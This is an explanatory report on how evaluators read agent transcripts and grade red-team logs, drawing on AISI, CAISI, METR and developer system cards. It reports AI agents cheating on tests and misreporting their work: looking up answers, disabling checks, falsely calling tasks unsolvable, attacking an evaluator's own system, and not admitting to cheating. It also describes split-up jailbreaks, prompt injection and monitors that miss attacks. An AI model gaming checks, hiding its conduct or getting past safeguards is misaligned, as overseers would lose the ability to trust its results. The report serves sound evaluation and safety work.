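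A score, like a reply, can hide what the model did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long software tasks could get, in hours of human work, before GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR didn't consider either number a robust measurement.

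### AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (AISI, 2025) gives the most detailed account of reading such a log. Nine models from two developers each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. In each exercise, the agent had to find a "flag", a secret string hidden in a simulated computer system. Many transcripts were over 10,000 words, and most had between 100 and 800 messages. At 30 minutes each, reading them all would take about 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work.

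AISI wanted to know whether the agents' scores reflected their real ability. Its staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the exercises. One attempt per model at each of these exercises would have been 90 transcripts, or 1.4% of the log. The staff noticed that some models refused to do the exercises, some gave up partway through, and others got stuck in loops. They then used software to find out how common these problems were.

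Counting messages revealed the worst problem. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this apology into the tool for submitting flags, which rejected it as an incorrect flag, and the attempt continued until the budget ran out. B4 used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The scoring system had recorded these refusals as failed attempts at hacking.

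A keyword search found one standard refusal sentence in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. It also found a usage-policy warning from the developer in 31% of B5's transcripts. AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the 10% refusal figure and the policy warnings to two different models, which seems to be a mistake.

Giving up was harder to find with keywords because models phrased it in many ways. One model began with "My dearest friend" and went on to call the obstacle insurmountable. AISI had GPT-4.1 check each of the agents' messages separately for a given statement, such as that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. In the failed attempts it checked, three models made statements like this, or asked the user for help, in 20% to 60% of their messages.

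Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking the whole log would cost around £2,100 per statement, though probably less because successful attempts were shorter. AISI first gave GPT-4.1 whole transcripts, but got more reliable results by giving it one message at a time. However, a grader that sees only one message can't detect when an agent contradicts what it said 200 messages earlier.

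After the review, AISI could no longer say whether B4 was able to solve the exercises it had refused to attempt. The results don't show how many other problems the log contained. AISI acknowledges that it had no fixed procedure for choosing transcripts or recording what readers saw, and that it only spot-checked GPT-4.1's answers. The first round of reading covered only failed attempts, so readers couldn't have found an agent that got the flag by cheating. A count of messages did rule out the crudest form of cheating, in which the agent guesses the flag immediately.

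### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI looked for problems in the successful attempts, and NIST, its parent agency, published the results in late 2025. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice. For example, an agent might look up the answer or satisfy the scoring software without doing the task.

CAISI had tested so many models that it considered reading every transcript infeasible. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the system it built instead, in which three language models review each transcript. Each model receives the agent's original score, the intended solution to the task, and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. For any cheating it finds, the model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI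 kept cases where the models' average confidence was at least 5.

The early versions were deliberately overzealous to reduce the risk of missing cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that reviewer models might flag any internet search, or any solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flagged transcripts, tightened the rubric, and saved their verdicts to test later versions. Adding the intended solutions to the reviewers' instructions helped a lot, because there are many legitimate ways to find a challenge's flag and the reviewers had been marking some of them as possible cheating.

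People then checked every successful case of cheating before CAISI reported it. These are the confirmed cases as a share of all logs from each test:

| Test | Task | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a flag | Looked up the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Looked up the repaired version | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
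| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a particular security flaw | Crashed the server in another way | 4.8% |

The small percentages represent very few transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried to fix 498 bugs, and CAISI found seven cases in the 2,490 transcripts. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it switched off the check instead. At 40 minutes per transcript, reading 100 chosen at random would have taken about 67 hours and given a reviewer only about a one in four chance of seeing any of the seven.

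The CVE-Bench cases were more concentrated, with several models finding the same loopholes in particular tasks. One task required GPT-4o to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o sent endless random data instead, and the scoring software recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. Reading one transcript like this can correct much more than one verdict, because closing the loophole fixes every later run of the task.

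Whether this was cheating is debatable, because CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench hadn't required agents to use the described flaw. CAISI has since added that requirement. Some of the 4.8% may reflect unclear instructions more than a tendency to break rules. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms from the reviewer models, which had been working from the same vague rules as the agents.

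Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench flags, some in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly.

### Following one scanner through seven steps

The two institutes later worked with METR, RAND and others on a common procedure. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, call an automated search for a defined event a scanner. It can be as simple as a list of keywords or as complicated as an LLM judge. Their example is a scanner for refusals in hacking exercises, the same problem that had spoiled B4's results:

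1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether anything had made the agents' scores invalid.
2. Organize the transcripts. The team removed empty and incomplete runs and put the rest into a database, where it could filter them by model and task.
3. Read some of them. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the team read a small set of transcripts, including some low-scoring ones. Some agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases, but reading showed that other agents had refused without using any of these words.
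4. Narrow the question. The team now asked whether refusals had caused the failures, and listed signs of refusal, such as an apology or a drift into unrelated activity.
5. Build the scanner. The team wrote instructions for a language model with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal. It tried them on 10 transcripts, then 20. Sometimes the model started doing the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the team made its role clearer.
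6. Test it against human labels. A researcher labelled a sample of transcripts and compared the labels with the scanner's.
7. Use the results. The team counted refusals by each model, and could then rerun the affected attempts.

The software for this was Inspect Scout, which is free and open source. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* says Scout can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. Scout also prompts an LLM scanner to cite the messages behind each verdict, so a person checking the verdict can go straight to those messages instead of reading all 800.

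The scanner read whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later, and a scanner that stopped at the first refusal would miss the compliance. AISI's earlier review had found scanning single messages more reliable, so a team may have to choose between a scanner that reads each message well and one that identifies how the attempt ended. The paper's open questions include how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

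In the step six test, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals in 400 transcripts. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 when there are no errors. By the standard formula, this score means the scanner made one mistake and the sample contained at least 200 real refusals. That is enough to estimate recall, but at most 200 transcripts had no refusal. Even with no false alarms among those, the test couldn't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, which would be a problem in a log where refusals are rare.

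Dubois and colleagues also found during the test that some agents had abandoned exercises by claiming they were unsolvable. The researchers added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same sample again. They say the change helped, but a fresh sample would have been a fairer test.

Some details of the example conflict. The setup describes 400 attempts at 40 exercises, but the database holds 1,247 transcripts from 15 exercises. The scanner is GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The researcher supposedly labelled a quarter of the transcripts, which would be 312 of the 1,247 or 100 of the 400. The example is useful for learning the steps, but its accuracy figures are a poor basis for predicting how well another scanner will work.

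The paper gives sound general advice on testing, including reading some unflagged transcripts and hiding the scanner's verdicts from raters. Judging harmfulness takes several raters, while one careful person can usually check whether a tool call succeeded. The test needs repeating after any change of model.

### How many failures the scanners miss

CAISI's rates are lower bounds, because people checked only the cheating that the reviewer models had found. The confidence cutoff may also have excluded some cases. If one reviewer gave a confidence of 9 and the others gave 3 and 2, the average would be 4.7, and the case would not count.

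A later paper, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes a system that groups similar transcripts and then has an agent investigate the suspicious groups. The system found 16 cases of cheating on Cybench, which the researchers confirmed by hand. CAISI had reported four. The 16 cases are 3.4% of 464 successful runs, whereas CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the percentages aren't comparable. The runs may also have been different, so CAISI didn't necessarily overlook 12 cases. Still, it would be unwise to treat the first search of a log as complete.

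The same system detected a developer cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line. The developer of the top entry had given its agent files containing the exact answers to at least two tasks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results that involved these files with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and it dropped to 14th place.

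Measuring what a scanner misses requires testing it on cases that people have found by other means. METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts for this purpose, and contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them. Some contained real cheating, and others came from models that METR had told to misbehave. On the reviewed transcripts, the best LLM monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad behavior while wrongly flagging 5% of the good behavior.

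A scanner with those rates would be useful but would still leave people with a lot to read. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating. A scanner with 85% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 26 of them, miss about four, and also flag about 500 transcripts without cheating. At 30 minutes each, reading everything it flagged would take around 260 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000. METR also warns that much of the prompted misbehavior was obvious, so subtler behavior might be harder to catch.

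AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a similar test. AISI ran an LLM monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it missed. This measures recall for familiar kinds of cheating, but both people and the monitor might miss a new kind. AISI therefore treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds, and people also review transcripts for all its published capability results. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

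Every model in that analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model was given a hacking exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. Asking models about their behavior was little help, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too.

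LLM judges of agent transcripts can share mistakes, as the jailbreak graders did. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tempts agents with shortcuts, two LLM judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. In 23 of these, the judges agreed with each other and everyone gave a clear answer, and the judges' verdict matched the human one in 18. Because these runs were unusually hard, the five shared errors are weak evidence of how often judges share mistakes.

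Reading random unflagged transcripts would help measure the misses, but their length makes this slow. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require reading 300 clean transcripts, which would take 150 hours at 30 minutes each.

### From capability tests to attack logs

Most of these transcripts record agents doing tasks, sometimes dishonestly, with no outside attacker. The method, including the early reading and the stored human labels, should still carry over fairly well to red teaming.

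The hidden failures would look different in red teaming. A refusal spoils a test of hacking ability, but here it is usually the result the developer wants. The equivalent of B4's apologies would be an agent that crashes before it opens the email containing the attack. Unless someone checks whether the agent read the email, the crash will be recorded as resistance to the attack.

Some attacks should be easier to grade than cheating, because code can search 800 messages for a particular payment, while cheating can take forms nobody has listed. But an attack log also contains text written to manipulate a language model, and an LLM scanner that reads the whole transcript is exposed to it. The graders in CAISI's search didn't face outsiders trying to mislead them.

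Error rates from these reports shouldn't be used to correct an attack log. As with jailbreak graders, error rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another, according to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), though the paper does not test its method on real agent evaluations. Going from honest work to deliberate attacks is probably a bigger change than switching agents.

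Some attacks can't be detected from any single transcript. Someone who wants ransomware could ask for a program that encrypts files in one conversation and a payment notice in another. Stein and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect such attacks by hiding six related requests among about 600 harmless ones. On biology requests, a monitor that read one transcript at a time was almost useless. Their own system did better, but its average precision was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect. Human raters who each read one transcript would have the same difficulty as the monitor, even if they read carefully.

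## Developer and tester case reports: where experts stay in the process

Companies that build large AI models must also grade attack logs, often in the few weeks before a release. They publish some of the results in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the cards from late 2026, software runs most of the attacks and grades many of the results. Experts mainly decide whether dangerous technical content would work and whether an apparent break of the model's safeguards is real.

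### What developers leave to software

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model against jailbreaks written by other language models. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Other attacker models held whole conversations with Astra and changed their approach as it answered. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is reasonable because real attackers keep trying, but more attempts also give the grader more chances to flag a safe response by mistake. A person should therefore read any flagged response before counting it as a failure.

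In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about 21 failures per 10,000 attacks. At a rate this low, small grading errors matter a lot. If the grader had missed another 21 failures per 10,000 attacks, the true failure rate would be twice the reported one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a similar setup for hacking. A language model takes the role of the human red teamer. It can send the target up to 400 requests and rewind the conversation to try another approach when safeguards block it. Code then checks whether the red-teaming model reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting an attacker-controlled server. Another grader checks for cheating.

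ExploitGym is a benchmark of 869 software flaws. The agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, and a judge model then checks that it used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was the same model as the one being tested. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the agent must already have captured the string, so a lenient judge could only let through a working attack on a different flaw. The benchmark's developers had also validated this kind of judge against transcripts audited by experts.

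Google's *Responsibility & Safety* describes both automated red teaming, in which an internal team constantly attacks Gemini, and the work of safety experts. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) reports that experts review each AI launch, and that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse afterwards. This is too general to show who decides whether an attack worked.

### Eleven candidate breaks

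The clearest account of human review in these cards describes an outside test. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic, the testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, or roughly 88 an hour. They reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

Reviewers then read the transcripts of all 11 sessions. In one, the model had found a flaw and patched it, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall goal. Six of the ten produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model.

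One of the four was an attack on Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and, when asked, ran the script that combined them. The weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic concludes that nobody got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided.

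An automated grader would have had trouble with these sessions because each request was permissible, and the verdict depends on the company's policy and on how much the second model contributed. Reading the 11 transcripts would also take only 22 hours, even at two hours each, compared with 542 hours to read all 6,500 requests at five minutes each.

But a review like this can only lower the number of breaks. Nobody reports reading a sample of the other requests to check for anything the testers had missed. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, and its view that weaker models could have done the same is an expectation, not a test result. A skeptical reader might count the Log4Shell session as a partial success for the attacker.

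The other outside tests of Fable 5.1 left less to dispute. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 questions in chat, half harmful and half "dual-use" (useful for both attack and defense). It got useful information for two questions, both dual-use.

Anthropic judges the severity of jailbreaks that survive review by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could find them. A single transcript isn't enough to judge any of the four, because they depend on what attackers already know and what other tools they have. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

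### When an outside tester finds a problem in time

Outside review is most useful while the developer can still change the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one such case. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26. It sent preliminary findings four days later and its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

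One test asks an agent to get dangerous DNA past the screening software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. A rater without biological training might well have judged that safe, but SecureBio points out that the same help could work on a harmful sequence.

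SecureBio reported the early version's behavior to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the public was never exposed to that behavior. The inner layer still matters because attackers sometimes get past the filters and because OpenAI can switch the filters off for trusted customers.

As is typical of biology testing, benchmarks measured knowledge, lab-related computer work and refusals, while SecureBio's virologists questioned the model by hand about high-risk topics. A benchmark detected the drop in refusals, which suggests that software is quite good at detecting changes in a model's behavior but less good at determining whether they are dangerous.

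### Would it work?

Experts have stayed involved longer in biology, chemistry and hacking than in other areas, chiefly because the main question there is often whether a model's instructions would work. This is much harder to judge than whether the model has agreed to help with a weapon, which anyone can see.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's expert red teaming of Mythos 5.1. Experts found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. The model readily revised its plans when challenged. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while those who didn't carried them forward, as a lay rater presumably would.

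Automated grading has similar problems. Anthropic used a DNA-screening test from SecureBio, but admits that the scoring rejects some approaches that might be valid and passes some designs that wouldn't produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to stop using the test. OpenAI reports that when SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, one response was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both of its criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the response and had doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability, so it isn't clear that the method would work in practice.

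Using software predictions in place of lab results creates a different problem. OpenAI had been scoring DNA designs with a program that predicts how strongly they bind to certain proteins. It now wants tests based on lab data, because a better score might only mean that the model had learned to copy the program's mistakes.

Hacking is easier to check because graders can run the code, but experts are still useful for judging whether the test was fair. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version.

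In this case the correction made little difference to the conclusion, but it could easily have made a big one. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes a protein test in which the model was supposed to choose among five candidates without knowing how many were right. People who analyzed the transcripts found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI retired that test as well.

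### How much to trust the experts

Expert verdicts are not fully reliable either. Anthropic asked its experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Of the three chemistry experts, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, about a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

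Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each teamed with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans and couldn't reliably tell which came from the teams with specialists. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

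Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise take this to mean that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. They may be right, but there were only five teams, and the graders might have missed real differences. The specialists had noticed a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model didn't mention, and the graders may have given such points little weight.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the same card, observes that most of the case for this conclusion rests on human red teamers' findings that the model lacks strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and a sense of its own limits.

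*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report in its latest exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold, but asks what score would have put it above, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a real leap. His complaint is fair, because adding experts doesn't help much if nobody has decided beforehand what findings would put a model above the threshold.

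Models might eventually take over this work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult lab questions, compared with SecureBio's expert baseline of 21.6%. But answering set questions is a different skill from spotting that a plausible plan would fail. The dose figures that Mythos 5.1 guessed in Anthropic's tests might also convince a judge from the same model family.

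Real experiments are a better check than either human review or automated grading. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model predicts whether each experiment supports a hypothesis, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But 21 results are too few for a precise score. No responsible lab would build a weapon to test a model's instructions, so expert judgment will probably remain the reference for the most dangerous material for some time.

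### One firm's rules for hacking requests

Scale, a company that sells red teaming, has published some of its method. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes two separate scores for each conversation, one for what the user asked and one for how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm.

Graders score the request before they read the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious, and a harmless answer can have the opposite effect. They then score the response by asking what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets working attack code only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation of the attack also has to write the code.

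The two scores together give the severity. A working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. This seems a good way to split the work, because a careful lay rater could probably handle much of the first score, while the second often needs an expert.

Scale also scores each conversation as a whole, so it counts three partial answers as a working tool if they add up to one. The Log4Shell session would be a hard case for this rule, because Fable 5.1 wrote the components in separate conversations.

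Scale uses an LLM judge to grade large numbers of responses. In September 2026 it sent 1,849 prompts to each of six models, and the judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44% of prompts. The two best were under 1%, or at most 18 responses each. At five minutes per response, a person could read 18 in an hour and a half, which would be worth doing because even a good judge might produce 18 false alarms in 1,849 responses. For agents that write and run code, Scale has cyber experts judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

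### ARES, a tool for expert red teamers

The Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES) is meant to give experts more to work with. Faculty, a British AI company, built it with SecureBio, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for it. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes how it works and reports a small experiment. Clarke leads Faculty's AI safety and security work, so this is a developer's account of its own product.

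Clarke starts from the problem that experts run out of time. They may have as little as ten hours to cover an entire field of misuse, and they spend part of that on questions that produce nothing useful. Two experts who begin with the same question can soon be having very different conversations, which makes it difficult to compare models.

With ARES, the expert names a topic and four pieces of software do the rest:

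1. One writes a varied batch of opening questions.
2. Another plays the attacker and continues each conversation with the target model for several turns.
3. A rater scores the conversations on criteria such as accuracy, detail, willingness to help and scale of harm, and cites passages to support its scores.
4. An orchestrator passes the results back, so that the next batch builds on the questions that led to riskier conversations.

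The expert can then filter the conversations by score, read the most worrying ones first, and take over at any point to continue a conversation by hand. At the museum with the treasure hunt, the simulated attacker might have moved on after the chatbot recommended a tall ladder, but an expert could go back to that reply and ask how tall the ladder should be.

ARES can drift toward answers that merely sound dangerous. This can happen in any search guided by a grader's scores. An expert who reads the top-ranked answers will notice the problem, but only after spending time on them.

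### The experiment with seven biologists

Seven biology experts from SecureBio tested ARES on two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. Faculty varied the order so that practice in the first session wouldn't favor either method.

In the chat window, the median was five conversations per session, though some ran to 50 messages. With ARES, participants generated hundreds of conversations, at 40 per run.

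Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in willingness to help, which rose significantly for both models. Some participants said ARES found more detailed and actionable answers. They preferred working by hand on questions that were creative or needed subtle judgment, and they had mixed feelings about the automated scores.

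With only seven people, at least six would lean the same way about one time in eight even if ARES made no difference. The result for willingness is more convincing than that because it appeared with both models, but the same people tested both.

Seeing more conversations is also likely to raise scores. If 2% of a model's conversations contain something dangerous, five conversations give a 10% chance of seeing at least one dangerous conversation and 200 give a 98% chance, even if the questions are no better. This isn't a flaw in ARES, since the tool is meant to find more, but a simpler program that sent out hundreds of ordinary questions might have done as well. Clarke says that whether the feedback loop improves the questions still needs to be tested.

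Willingness is also the criterion that needs the least expertise, since a lay rater can often tell whether a model is cooperating. The reason to hire a biologist is to judge accuracy and actionability, and the evidence that ARES helps with those is weaker. Clarke also acknowledges that it is unclear whether the results would carry over to models with strong safeguards, because most of the automated conversations might end in refusals.

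Clarke thinks red teaming is now limited by analysis rather than exploration. At five minutes per conversation, an expert could read about 120 in ten hours, the output of three ARES runs. ARES makes it much easier to find material to read, but choosing what to read becomes more important.

### Comparing the human checkpoints

People take part at five main points in these cases. The table compares those points, using RAND's figure of five minutes per item where it fits. The other figures are rough guesses.

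| Human checkpoint | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric | Unclear rules that would affect every verdict | A few days of expert time for each kind of attack | Tricks and harms that nobody thought of |
| Validating the grader | Consistent errors on familiar material | 42 hours for 500 labels | Errors on new models and new attacks |
| Reviewing top-ranked cases | False alarms that look serious | 17 hours for 200 cases | Everything the grader ranked low |
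| Spot-checking unflagged cases | Missed attacks, including unfamiliar ones | 25 hours for 300 cases | Rare misses |
| Signing off severe findings | Faulty tests and exaggerated severity | Hours per finding, but few findings | Anything that nobody reported |

Experts are probably most useful when they review the rubric, because one correction there affects every later verdict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar review for its biology classifier. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on changes to the classifier's written rules, then built new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. The new version blocks far fewer harmless questions. This classifier protects a live product, but the rules for a red-team grader could be reviewed the same way.

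Writing a rubric also means settling questions that have no purely technical answer. Anthropic deliberately grades responses to one set of harmful requests strictly. In one scenario, the model refused to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Such answers count against the model, even though many of them discourage drug use. A drug counsellor might have graded them as acceptable, which would have raised the model's score without making it any safer.

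Reviewing the top-ranked cases, which ARES is built for, is the most natural checkpoint but also the one most likely to give false reassurance. Suppose a log has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Experts spend 17 hours reading the 200 with the highest scores and find 60 dangerous ones. The review seems productive, but it misses the other 40, which are among the 9,800 conversations the experts did not read.

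If the experts also read 300 of those at random, they would expect to find one or two, with a 29% chance of finding none. A spot check of this size is therefore good for detecting a grader that misses hundreds of attacks, but not one that misses 40.

Lay raters could do much of that reading. They would only have to pick out the conversations in which the model seemed to help, and an expert would judge whether the help was real. If 10 of the 300 looked suspicious, the expert's work would fall from 25 hours to less than one. Lay raters might overlook help that doesn't look like help, as with the harmless DNA sequence, so an expert should probably read a few of the conversations they pass.

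Signing off severe findings also takes little work, because few cases reach this stage. The reviewers of the 11 candidate breaks and the experts who examined the browser both did this job. The people who sign off usually work for the developer, which is a weakness of this step.

Security guidance gives more prominence to the attack than to the grading. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice, divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026): planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Writing the rubric fits into planning, and the sign-off fits into impact assessment. No phase is named for validating a grader or checking what it passed. A team that follows these phases would benefit from scheduling both tasks, perhaps at the start of impact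 assessment, because they are easy to skip when the list of flagged attacks is long.

### Limits of self-reported practice

Developers decide what goes into their system cards, and outsiders usually can't see the transcripts. Anthropic's account of the 11 candidate breaks is unusually detailed, but readers still can't check it against the transcripts. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because of a misconfigured test. The company deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, but few outsiders could have discovered it.

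Outside testers help, but only to a limited extent. SecureBio kept control of its methods, but it depended on OpenAI for access and had 18 days from first access to final report. Scale and Faculty sell services and are more likely to publish a method that worked than one that didn't. The reports may be accurate, but these limits make them poor evidence of how common a practice is or how often it fails.

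*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemistry and biology evaluations with a reporting standard called STREAM. It argues that testing before release is sometimes rushed, and that more detailed reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A complete report can still describe a bad test, but readers would have a chance to notice the flaws.

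Case reports would give a much clearer picture of human review if they included the number of attempts, how many of them people read, how reviewers chose which to read, and how often they overturned the software's verdict. The overturn rate matters most. If reviewers changed 2% of the verdicts in a random sample, readers could put some trust in the rest, but if they changed 30%, the automated results would need correcting before anyone relied on them.
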